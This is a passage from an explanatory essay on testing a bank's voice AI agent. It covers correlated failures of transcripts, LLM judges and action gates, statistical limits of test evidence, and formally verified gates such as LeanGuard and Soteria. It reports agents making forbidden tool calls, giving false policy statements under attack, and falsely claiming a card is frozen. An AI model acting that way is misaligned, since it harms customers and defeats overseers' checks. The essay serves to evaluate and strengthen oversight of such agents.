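A faulty transcript is the clearest example of a single error that several layers of a voice system can miss. If the customer in the earlier example asks to freeze the card ending in 4419 and the recogniser writes 4490, the gate lets the agent freeze the wrong card because both belong to the customer. The real-time check finds that the agent's words match the transcript and the tool result, and an LLM judge later passes the call on the same evidence. The agent, the gate, the real-time check and the judge all relied on the same incorrect transcript.

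Changing the judge's model would not help, because the correct digits are missing from its input. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found a similar pattern in spoken questions with added noise. Transcript errors reduced different language models' performance by similar relative amounts, even though some models were much better to begin with.

All four layers can also miss an error caused by a gap in the written policy. The lost-card policy lets a caller verify their identity with a phone number instead of an address, and the gate allows a replacement to any address on file. Suppose a customer moved last month and has not told the bank. They verify by phone number, the agent never mentions the address, and the new card goes to their old home. The assertions, the real-time check, the gate and the judge's criteria all come from the same policy, which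 doesn't require the agent to confirm the address, so the call passes all four layers.

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s by having separate teams write the same program and checking whether the programs fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. The agents wrote 48 usable programs in three languages from one specification for a missile-defence calculation. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

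Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in some difficult geometry, and a smaller group diverged where the specification was ambiguous about angles. Using a different language or coding agent did not remove the overlap. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The experiment used a single specification, so the size of the effect may differ for a bank's policy, but hard or unclear passages are likely to confuse whoever implements them.

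### How much language models' errors overlap

The agent, the real-time check, the second model in a gate and the judge may all be language models, possibly from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

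If a judge would have made the same mistake as the agent, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the two sentences in each pair were related. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

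9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correct answers came from a majority of 100 people, who were sometimes closely divided, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also no better than its best member, which is hard to explain if the judges' errors were independent.

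Chen found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems with definite answers, or 5.2%. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 95% interval is wide because 17 is a small count, but the whole interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, is above the prediction.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring layers like a voice agent's. Yang tested checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as deleting a database, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check used 174 coded rules to search the action's text for patterns, and the others were LLM judges.

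| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Coded rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean miss rate. The two judges equal about 1.3 independent layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), and the rules and the judge together equal about 2.1. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same company.

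These figures don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang found no sign of a link between their errors, but the data were too sparse to rule one out. Part of the overlap between judges arises because some cases are harder than others. Yang estimates this share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

### Checks that fail in different ways

Yang's results suggest that the bank should choose each check for what it adds to the others. In one test, the coded rules missed 13.9% of bad actions, and an extra set of rules cut that to 11.1%. The extra set caught nothing new when added to any three of the judges, because those judges already caught the additional bad actions it had found.

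A check that uses the recording can correct a faulty transcript. The bank could transcribe the caller's digits with a second recogniser from another company, and send the call to a person when the two disagree. OpenAI's *realtime out of band transcription* describes a different method, where the speech-to-speech model that runs the call also transcribes what the caller said. That transcript could help a reviewer see how the agent interpreted the caller. However, a model that mistook 4419 for 4490 may well do so again, so the method is a poor test of what the caller said.

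Access to audio can't correct a model's reasoning errors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared a model that takes in speech directly with a cascade built on the same language model. When both misclassified a news story's topic, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of those joint errors. A bank that replaces a text judge with an audio judge built on the same language model may therefore still miss most of the problems the old judge missed.

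Audio models can also get exact details wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a model that recognised a request for music but changed "rap" to "rock". The evidence on noise is mixed. Billa's cascades lost less accuracy than the speech models when other people were talking in the background, while the Korean study found the reverse. The studies used different models and languages, so the bank would have to test candidates on its own phone recordings.

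Company records are another source of evidence, and no language model has to interpret them. They don't show leaks. They also don't show a misheard card number at the time of the call, though later records might. If someone tries to pay with the frozen card the next morning and enters the right PIN, the customer probably never lost that card. This evidence arrives late, and only if the customer tries to use the card.

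The third remedy is to combine checks built in different ways, such as coded rules, a language model and a person. But the rules have to suit the task. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a set from areas they were not written for. Even if a check like that is fully independent, it will let through about half of the failures that the other check misses.

Adding a human reviewer helps only if someone actually reviews the requests. One of Yang's judges often answered "review", meaning that a human should decide, instead of "block". The judge missed 1.4% of bad actions if every "review" counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. A bank whose gate holds unusual requests for an employee should therefore measure how many bad requests employees reject, not how many the gate sends them.

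The bank needs evidence from outside the policy to fill gaps in it, because none of these remedies does so. Such evidence includes complaints, returned post and findings from reviewers who check whether the customer got what they needed as well as whether the agent followed the rules.

### From a failed call to the next release

The layers can also improve one another, because a failure found in review can become a simulated test. CMSWire's *Proving AI Agents are Ready for Customers*, a page for a webinar by the testing company Cyara, recommends doing this for every failure on live calls. The bank would do it in four steps.

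First, testers turn the failed call into a scenario. For the misheard card, they create a customer with cards ending in 4419 and 4490, recreate the noise on the line, and add an assertion that only the card ending in 4419 may change. If the current agent never fails when they run it on this scenario, the scenario does not reproduce the problem.

Second, developers change the agent, and testers run the new scenario again. One pass is weak evidence that the change worked, because the agent's behavior varies between attempts. If the fault appeared in 20% of attempts before the change, an agent that hadn't improved would still pass a single attempt 80% of the time, but it would pass 14 in a row only 4% of the time.

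Third, testers run regression tests, which repeat the old scenarios to find out whether the change broke something else. Vapi, which sells a platform for voice agents, gives an example in which a manager edits a sales agent's instructions to handle a new objection about price. The tests then show that the agent has stopped confirming whether callers are eligible. Vapi's software can automatically block a release when the pass rate drops.

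The bank has to set that limit carefully. If an agent has a 2% chance of randomly failing each of 200 scenarios, a rule that blocks the release after any failure would block even an unchanged agent 98% of the time. The bank could allow a small drop in the overall pass rate but investigate every leak of account details.

Fourth, the bank sends a small share of live calls to the new version. Voice-agent platforms now support this. Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)* shows a deployment with 90% of sessions on one version and 10% on another. Google's logs record which version handled each turn, so a company can compare the two versions' tool results. ElevenLabs also lets customers split calls by percentage, and it keeps fixed snapshots of each version so they can return to an earlier one.

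The bank should decide before the release what would make it roll back, meaning return all calls to the old version. Suppose the old agent fails 2% of calls, the new one receives 500 calls, and reviewers grade all of them accurately. The bank could roll back as soon as it counts 17 failures. If the new agent is as good as the old one, it has less than a 3% chance of reaching 17. If it fails 4% of calls, the chance is almost 80%. At that rate, about 20 customers would have a failed call, compared with 400 if the new version had taken all 10,000 of the bank's monthly calls.

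A staged release can't reveal a small change in a rare failure. If the agent leaks account details on one call in 1,000, the bank should expect an average of 0.5 leaks in 500 calls, and one if the rate doubles. Simulated calls designed to provoke leaks are a much better test.

ElevenLabs suggests comparing versions of an agent by customer satisfaction, the share of calls that need no human, conversion, handling time, delay and cost. An agent that falsely says "your card is frozen" and ends the call could score better on several of these measures. The bank would have to add its own assertions to the comparison, and grade both versions in the same weeks with the same reviewers.

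### When earlier results no longer apply

A test result applies only to the model, prompt, tools and policy that produced it. Vapi's sales agent shows how an edit to one part of a prompt can affect another part. A policy change can make the tests themselves wrong, for instance if the bank starts requiring a freeze instead of an offer of one.

Vendors can also force a change of model. OpenAI shut down one version of its smaller voice model, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06, on 23 July 2026 and will shut down gpt-realtime on 20 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. It gives at least six months' notice for most generally available models, but may give only two weeks for preview models. After a shutdown, a bank may have no old version to roll back to.

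A company that runs Romanian-language phone agents described the consequences in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*. It had chosen the October 2025 version after what it called thousands of hours of testing. When it tried the replacement OpenAI then recommended, the agent told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department when it did not. The company did not publish its transcripts, so it is unclear how often this happened. Its earlier tests could not have revealed the error because only the new model made it.

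Results also become outdated when a check changes. Yang ran the same cases through two versions of Claude Sonnet as the judge. Version 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 bad actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 good ones. Version 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. An older set of results, recorded as coming from version 4.6 but with different instructions and larger batches, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so the instructions or batch size may matter as well as the model.

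The bank may not know that a model has changed. Yang requested one version of another judge, Claude Opus, but received a different one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. The bank should save that field with every test result and live call.

A judge also needs rechecking when only the agent has changed, because the judge's error rates can vary with the kind of conversation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends correcting a judge's scores only where human-labelled examples cover the new agent's behaviour.

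Reusing the same tests can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a prompt on 100 scenarios, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 87% by luck. The bank would then release that version expecting about 87 successes in every 100 calls, but it would get about 80, the same as with any other version.

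Fixing the failures a test set exposes and then reusing the set inflates scores further. Yang's rules missed 6.2% of bad actions in the set that developers had used to tune them. They missed 6.1% in a second set, but developers had also added rules to fix failures there and kept those cases in the set. They missed 52.9% in a third set that developers had not used. That set also covered unfamiliar areas, such as cloud accounts and software packages, so tuning explains only part of the gap.

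A bank that turns every failed call into a regression test is doing the same thing. The tests can still detect the return of an old fault, but their pass rate will overestimate how well the agent handles new calls. To estimate that, the bank needs a separate set of scenarios drawn from recent calls and hidden from developers. Once developers use one of these scenarios to fix the agent, testers should move it to the regression tests and replace it with a new one.

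## How test evidence differs from a guarantee of correctness

Suppose the bank's agent handles 300 new scenarios, all hidden from its developers, without a single failure. The bank might then make any of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- No failure occurred in 300 calls.
- The agent fails on fewer than 1% of calls, with 95% confidence.
- The agent cannot order a replacement card for an unverified caller, provided that every order passes through the action gate and the bank's records are correct.

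The count of clean calls is a fact about past calls, but the 1% limit is an inference about future ones and could be wrong. The claim about unverified callers is a guarantee that covers every possible call, including kinds nobody has tested, because it follows from the gate's code and the stated assumptions. But it rules out only one kind of failure, so the agent could still misquote a fee on every call.

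### The rule of three

If every call has the same chance *p* of failing, and calls are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use this formula for systems such as flight controls. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean calls, testers set this chance to 5%:

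(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean calls, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the bank puts the agent on all its phone lines and the agent takes 10,000 calls a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 100 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000, or one failure a day, would take about 30,000 clean calls. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

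An agent that fails on 1% of calls has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 test calls. One that fails on 0.1% of calls has a 74% chance, so passing all 300 is weak evidence against rare failures.

The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, because calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the agent. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no knowledge. After a period *t₀* without failure, this observer should believe that the chance of a further period *t* without failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). Measured in calls, this means that after 300 clean calls, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 will be clean, but only a 2.9% chance of a clean day of 10,000 calls. After 30,000 clean calls, the chance of a clean day is 75%.

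### Future calls must resemble the tested ones

The rule of three assumes that the test calls are a random sample of the calls the agent will receive. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that testers had no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

Simulated calls rarely meet this condition. If testers run 100 scenarios three times each, they have 300 calls but only 100 situations. If no scenario includes a television in the background, the results give no upper bound on how often the agent fails when one is on. A television can make a large difference, as the calls in VAmoS Energy showed. A random sample of live calls solves this problem, but testers can collect one only after the agent has started serving customers.

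The grading also has to be accurate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. As a result, more of the remaining doubt concerns the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that determines whether each result is correct.

An LLM often judges whether a voice agent's calls succeeded. If the judge catches only a share *s* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* calls with no flags rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). If it catches 20% of failures and flags none of 300 calls, the limit is about 5%, and the bank would need 1,500 unflagged calls to reach 1%.

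Finally, the agent has to stay the same, because a new model, prompt or repair makes the earlier count out of date. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. If the agent fails on call 299 and developers fix the problem, they can't add the 298 earlier successes to the new version's total.

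### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers encountered the limits of testing decades ago. Some flight systems are allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers would have to run one copy of such a system for about 1.1 million years before they could expect a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

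A bank may want leaks of account details to be extremely rare, such as no more than one per million calls. Evidence for that limit would require about 3 million calls without a leak. At 10,000 calls a day, this would take 300 days, and the agent could not change during that time.

Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command-and-control system whose developers repaired faults during testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining faults are increasingly rare and hard to find.

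The bank might avoid such long tests by multiplying the miss rates of its layers, but this assumes the layers fail independently. Suppose the agent tries to reveal account details on 1% of calls, and two checks each miss 1% of those attempts. Under that assumption, one call in a million would lead to a leak.

Butler and Finelli show that no feasible test could confirm independence at rates this low. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and badly overestimate the system's reliability. Similarly, 30,000 calls without a leak support an upper limit of 1 leak in 10,000 calls, which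 is a hundred times higher than the bank's calculated rate.

The claims that testing can support depend on how much relevant evidence testers can collect. Littlewood and Strigini had argued only this, and in 2011 they complained that even sympathetic readers had misread it as a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. A bank can probably run 30,000 simulated lost-card calls, so the quality of the simulation and grading may limit its claims more than the number of calls.

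### Can anyone guarantee an open conversation?

More tests can lower the limit on an agent's failure rate, but they can't bring it to zero. A guarantee would have to come from a proof. The case against ever proving that an open conversation will be correct rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification of the right answer to everything a caller might say.
2. Nobody can prove what the language model will output in every conversation.
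3. The agent may mishear the caller, so a right answer to the transcript can be a wrong answer to the caller.

If all three premises hold without exception, no such guarantee is possible. But each has exceptions that matter to the bank.

The first premise, that there is no agreed definition of a right answer, is hard to dispute for conversation in general. Informed reviewers disagree about how much sympathy an agent should express, and an answer can be literally true but misleading. Without an agreed definition, no one can prove that an agent's answers are right.

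The exception is a fixed disclosure. Suppose the bank has to tell every caller that it records the call. Ordinary code can play a recording, already checked by employees, before connecting the caller to the agent. The specification is complete because it consists of exact words at an exact point in the call. Using a recording also removes the risk that a language model changes the words or a synthesiser misreads them. If the phone system works, the bank can guarantee that it plays the recording on every call, though not that the caller listens.

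The bank could extend this method to some of the agent's claims. When the freeze tool returns success, code could play a recording of "Your card is now frozen". The recording would always match the tool's result, but the model could still claim a freeze in its own words at another point in the call. To prevent this entirely, the bank would have to limit the agent to recordings, which would make it a phone menu.

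The second premise is true of current methods but isn't logically necessary. A language model is a program, and in principle people can prove things about programs. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no such problem. It is much harder to prove things about a model that can discuss anything with anyone.

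However, a guarantee does not have to depend on the model. An action gate can block a forbidden order whatever the model outputs, and Frost's pattern-matching program can withhold the text that completes a forbidden phrase. The second premise therefore rules out only guarantees that depend on the model choosing correctly.

The third premise applies only to speech, not to digits entered on the keypad, although a caller can still press the wrong key or misremember which card is missing.

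The most serious obstacle to a guarantee of correctness is the lack of a specification. Speech recognition and methods of proof may improve, but neither would settle what counts as a right answer. Without a specification, no one can guarantee that every reply will be right, though guarantees about actions, fixed wording and facts that callers enter themselves may still be possible.

### LeanGuard's proof

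Two systems published in November 2026 come with guarantees of this narrower kind. Both work with text agents, and neither paper reports a test on voice calls.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe an action gate written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before each tool call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the company's records and applies three types of rule. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid bans an action outright. The tool call runs only if:

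- at least one permit applies
- every requirement holds
- no forbid applies
- the software can evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

Because of the last condition, a missing or garbled record leads to a refusal.

Rules can also depend on earlier events. ONCE is true if an event happened earlier, PREVIOUS is true if a condition held at the last relevant event, and SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously since some event. A bank could use these operators to require a freeze before a replacement.

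Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every policy and every possible history of events. Lean checks the proof once, when developers build the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for a proof during a conversation. Like FORGE's guarantee, this one depends on complete coverage of tool calls and accurate facts.

The researchers tested the LeanGuard gate on 278 airline, retail and phone-company tasks from τ²-bench with five Qwen models. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls in 28 of 1,390 conversations without the gate, and none with it. The zero was certain in advance, because the researchers counted violations using the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. The test is more informative about the gate's effect on task success, which fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the gate explained its refusals, a difference that could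 be due to chance, and to 68.9% when it did not.

An LLM judge still found a broken rule in 6.5% of the conversations where LeanGuard explained its refusals, compared with 9.7% without a gate. Some of these verdicts were wrong because the judge hadn't seen the records LeanGuard used. Others concerned rules the researchers had left out of the Lean policy, such as when to transfer a customer to a person.

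A separate test measured how well agents resisted attackers' malicious instructions. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers had given the agents almost no permission to change records, so the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks rarely required changes to records. On those tasks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without it.

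Across all these tests, 289 direct and indirect attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. LeanGuard allowed no record changes in any of them. The harm was in what the agent said, such as a false statement of policy or a misreported bill, and LeanGuard's proof doesn't cover the agent's speech.

### Soteria's verified plans

No gate can make the agent take the next necessary step. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent makes any tool call.

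First, a language model writes the plan as a graph of steps, with conditions that determine which branch to take. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every tool call receives valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path follows the company's policy. In one example, a plan cancels a flight booking without checking whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model uses the error message to repair it, with up to eight retries.

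The agent then uses the plan as a guide but can depart from it, so a separate monitor checks each tool call against the policy and blocks any that would violate it. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent which steps remain.

In 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no policy violations. The guarantee comes mainly from the monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, 80% of airline tasks were free of violations for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100%.

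Agents that followed the policy every time still failed some tasks. Success rates ranged from 9.3%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on long computer tasks, to 90.4%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks. GPT-5.4-mini followed every encoded rule in all 114 retail tasks but completed only 35.1% of them.

Soteria still improved results in most settings. On airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without a violation 88.0% of the time with Soteria, compared with 56.0% with the best alternative. On the long computer tasks, however, the same model reached the intended result less often with Soteria (18.6% of the time) than without any protection (30.2%), though most of the unprotected successes involved a violation.

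A verified plan could help with a lost card because it can require a later step. For example, the bank could reject any plan that ends without either a replacement order or a transfer to an employee. But the bank couldn't guarantee that every call ends this way, since the caller can hang up. Soteria also writes a new plan after each customer message, which raised the average cost of an airline task for GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. On the phone, the caller might also have to wait for each plan.

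### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The guarantees of LeanGuard and Soteria apply to formal rules translated from the company's policy. In both projects, a language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand. While auditing Soteria's results, the researchers found that they had encoded some policies incorrectly and left others out. The proofs could not have revealed these mistakes, because they start from the rules as written.

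A small difference in wording can cause an error. Suppose the bank requires a card to be frozen before it is replaced, and writes the rule with LeanGuard's ONCE operator, which checks that a freeze succeeded earlier. This rule would let the agent freeze card 4490 and then replace card 4419. The bank can restrict the rule to events involving the same card, but the agent could still freeze 4419, unfreeze it at the caller's request, and then order the replacement while the old card is active. To prevent this, the bank needs to use SINCE to require that nobody has unfrozen the card since the freeze. LeanGuard would enforce all three versions perfectly, but only the last matches the bank's policy.

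The bank can look for such mistakes by testing the rules on examples, including calls it knows the gate should refuse. These tests also provide evidence, not proof. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software in general in 1993, writing that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property was false in practice.

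### A proved gate and a misheard "yes"

Even with the right rules, the gate can act on false information. LeanGuard requires a record that the customer has confirmed the exact action, and the agent can use each confirmation only once. The proof covers the check for this record, but not the step that turns a conversation into a record. In the experiments, a language model stood in for a trusted confirmation screen, and it sometimes got the customer's approval wrong. In one case, it left out a limit the customer had placed on the payment.

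A phone call has no such screen. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I replace the card ending in 4490?" The caller says "nah", but the recogniser writes "yeah". The software records a confirmation for 4490, the gate finds a valid record, and the bank cancels the wrong card. The proof is still correct because the gate followed its rules.

The bank can estimate this risk only by testing. If the recogniser turns one in every 1,000 refusals into a confirmation, a gate proved correct will let through unwanted replacements at about the same rate. Asking the caller to press 1 to confirm might lower that rate, but a better proof would not.

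The possible guarantees for a lost-card call therefore depend on the part of the call:

| Part of the call | What the bank can guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded disclosure | The phone system plays the exact words before the agent speaks | The phone system works and holds the right recording |
| Card number entered by keypad | The gate uses the digits the caller pressed | The digits go straight to the gate |
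| Replacement order | The order is for the verified customer's own frozen card | Every order passes through the gate, and the rules and records are correct |
| Spoken confirmation | No order goes through without a recorded "yes" | None that makes the recorded "yes" reliable, so the bank has to measure the recogniser's error rate |
| Answer to an open question | Nothing about whether the answer is right | None would be enough without a specification of the right answer |

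### When a vendor promises "never"

Companies that sell real-time checks sometimes use the language of a guarantee when they offer only test evidence, or none. On its product page *Guardrails 2.0*, ElevenLabs warns that a single unintended response can damage trust or break compliance rules, then promises that the product "ensures that never happens".

The rest of the page and the company's documentation support a much weaker claim. The page's FAQ says guardrails "significantly reduce risk" and work best as part of a broader compliance strategy. The ready-made checks are off by default. The page also says checks run before a response reaches the user, but in the streaming mode that ElevenLabs recommends for voice, callers may hear the start of a forbidden reply. The documentation describes the product as an alpha release, still under development, and warns that some changes may break existing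 setups.

The company does publish these limits, and readers may not take advertising literally, but a bank that relied on the promise might decide that it didn't need an action gate. ElevenLabs could reasonably guarantee that its software sends every reply to a check once the customer has switched the check on. But the check is itself a language model and can reach the wrong verdict, so its accuracy has to be stated as an error rate. The product page gives no error rate, number of test calls or description of the tests.

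The page mentions a certification and access to insurance for AI agents. Insurance is useful because failures remain possible, and it can pay for some of the damage they cause.

A vendor might also point to its record with other customers. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence such a record should give someone with no other information. If all *n* earlier products made with the same method met their reliability requirement, the next one has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of meeting its own. Eight successes out of eight give a chance of 90%. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, which may not be true of a clinic's booking agent and a bank's card agent.

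### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

A customer who acts on false information from an agent suffers the same loss however well the company tested it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights, but Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy, which another page on its website explained, did not allow applications after travel.

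British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the company's website and the company was responsible for all the information there. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

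Testing can still matter legally after the decision. Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. A company with good records of its tests might have a stronger defence against a similar claim. But passing those tests would not make a false statement true or transfer responsibility for it to the software.

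The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. According to the law firm Ashurst, the guidance treats this responsibility as the same as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it explains how the regulator interprets existing consumer law. A bank therefore could not rely on a vendor's promise that an agent will "never" do something illegal to protect it.

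### Human staff carry no guarantee either

The lack of a guarantee of correctness in open conversation is not a good reason by itself to reject voice agents. Bank employees also mishear card numbers, skip steps and misstate fees, and nobody asks for proof that they won't before letting them answer the phone. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that, because human surgeons were known to make mistakes, a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce the overall risk.

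By that reply, the bank should choose between agents and people by comparing their failure rates, so it would have to measure both. It could apply the same four lost-card assertions to a random sample of employees' calls. If employees failed on 3% of calls and the agent on 2%, the agent would be better on that measure, although neither would be guaranteed to handle every call correctly. The bank would also have to compare leaks separately from skipped freeze offers, because some failures are worse than others.

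Average error rates don't show how far a single mistake can spread. If one employee misunderstands the rule on replacement fees and takes 60 calls a day, at most 60 callers a day hear the wrong fee. An agent that takes 10,000 calls a day could repeat the same mistake to every caller who asks. A bad training manual can also mislead a whole team, but the employees may not all make the same mistake, and one of them may question the rule. However, the bank can test the agent on 30,000 simulated calls before it speaks to a customer, which would be impossible with a new employee.

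Available guarantees are worth using even though people make mistakes too. Banks train employees not to make unauthorised payments, but their software can also refuse such a payment, whoever requests it. The same check can protect customers from mistakes by an AI agent or an employee.
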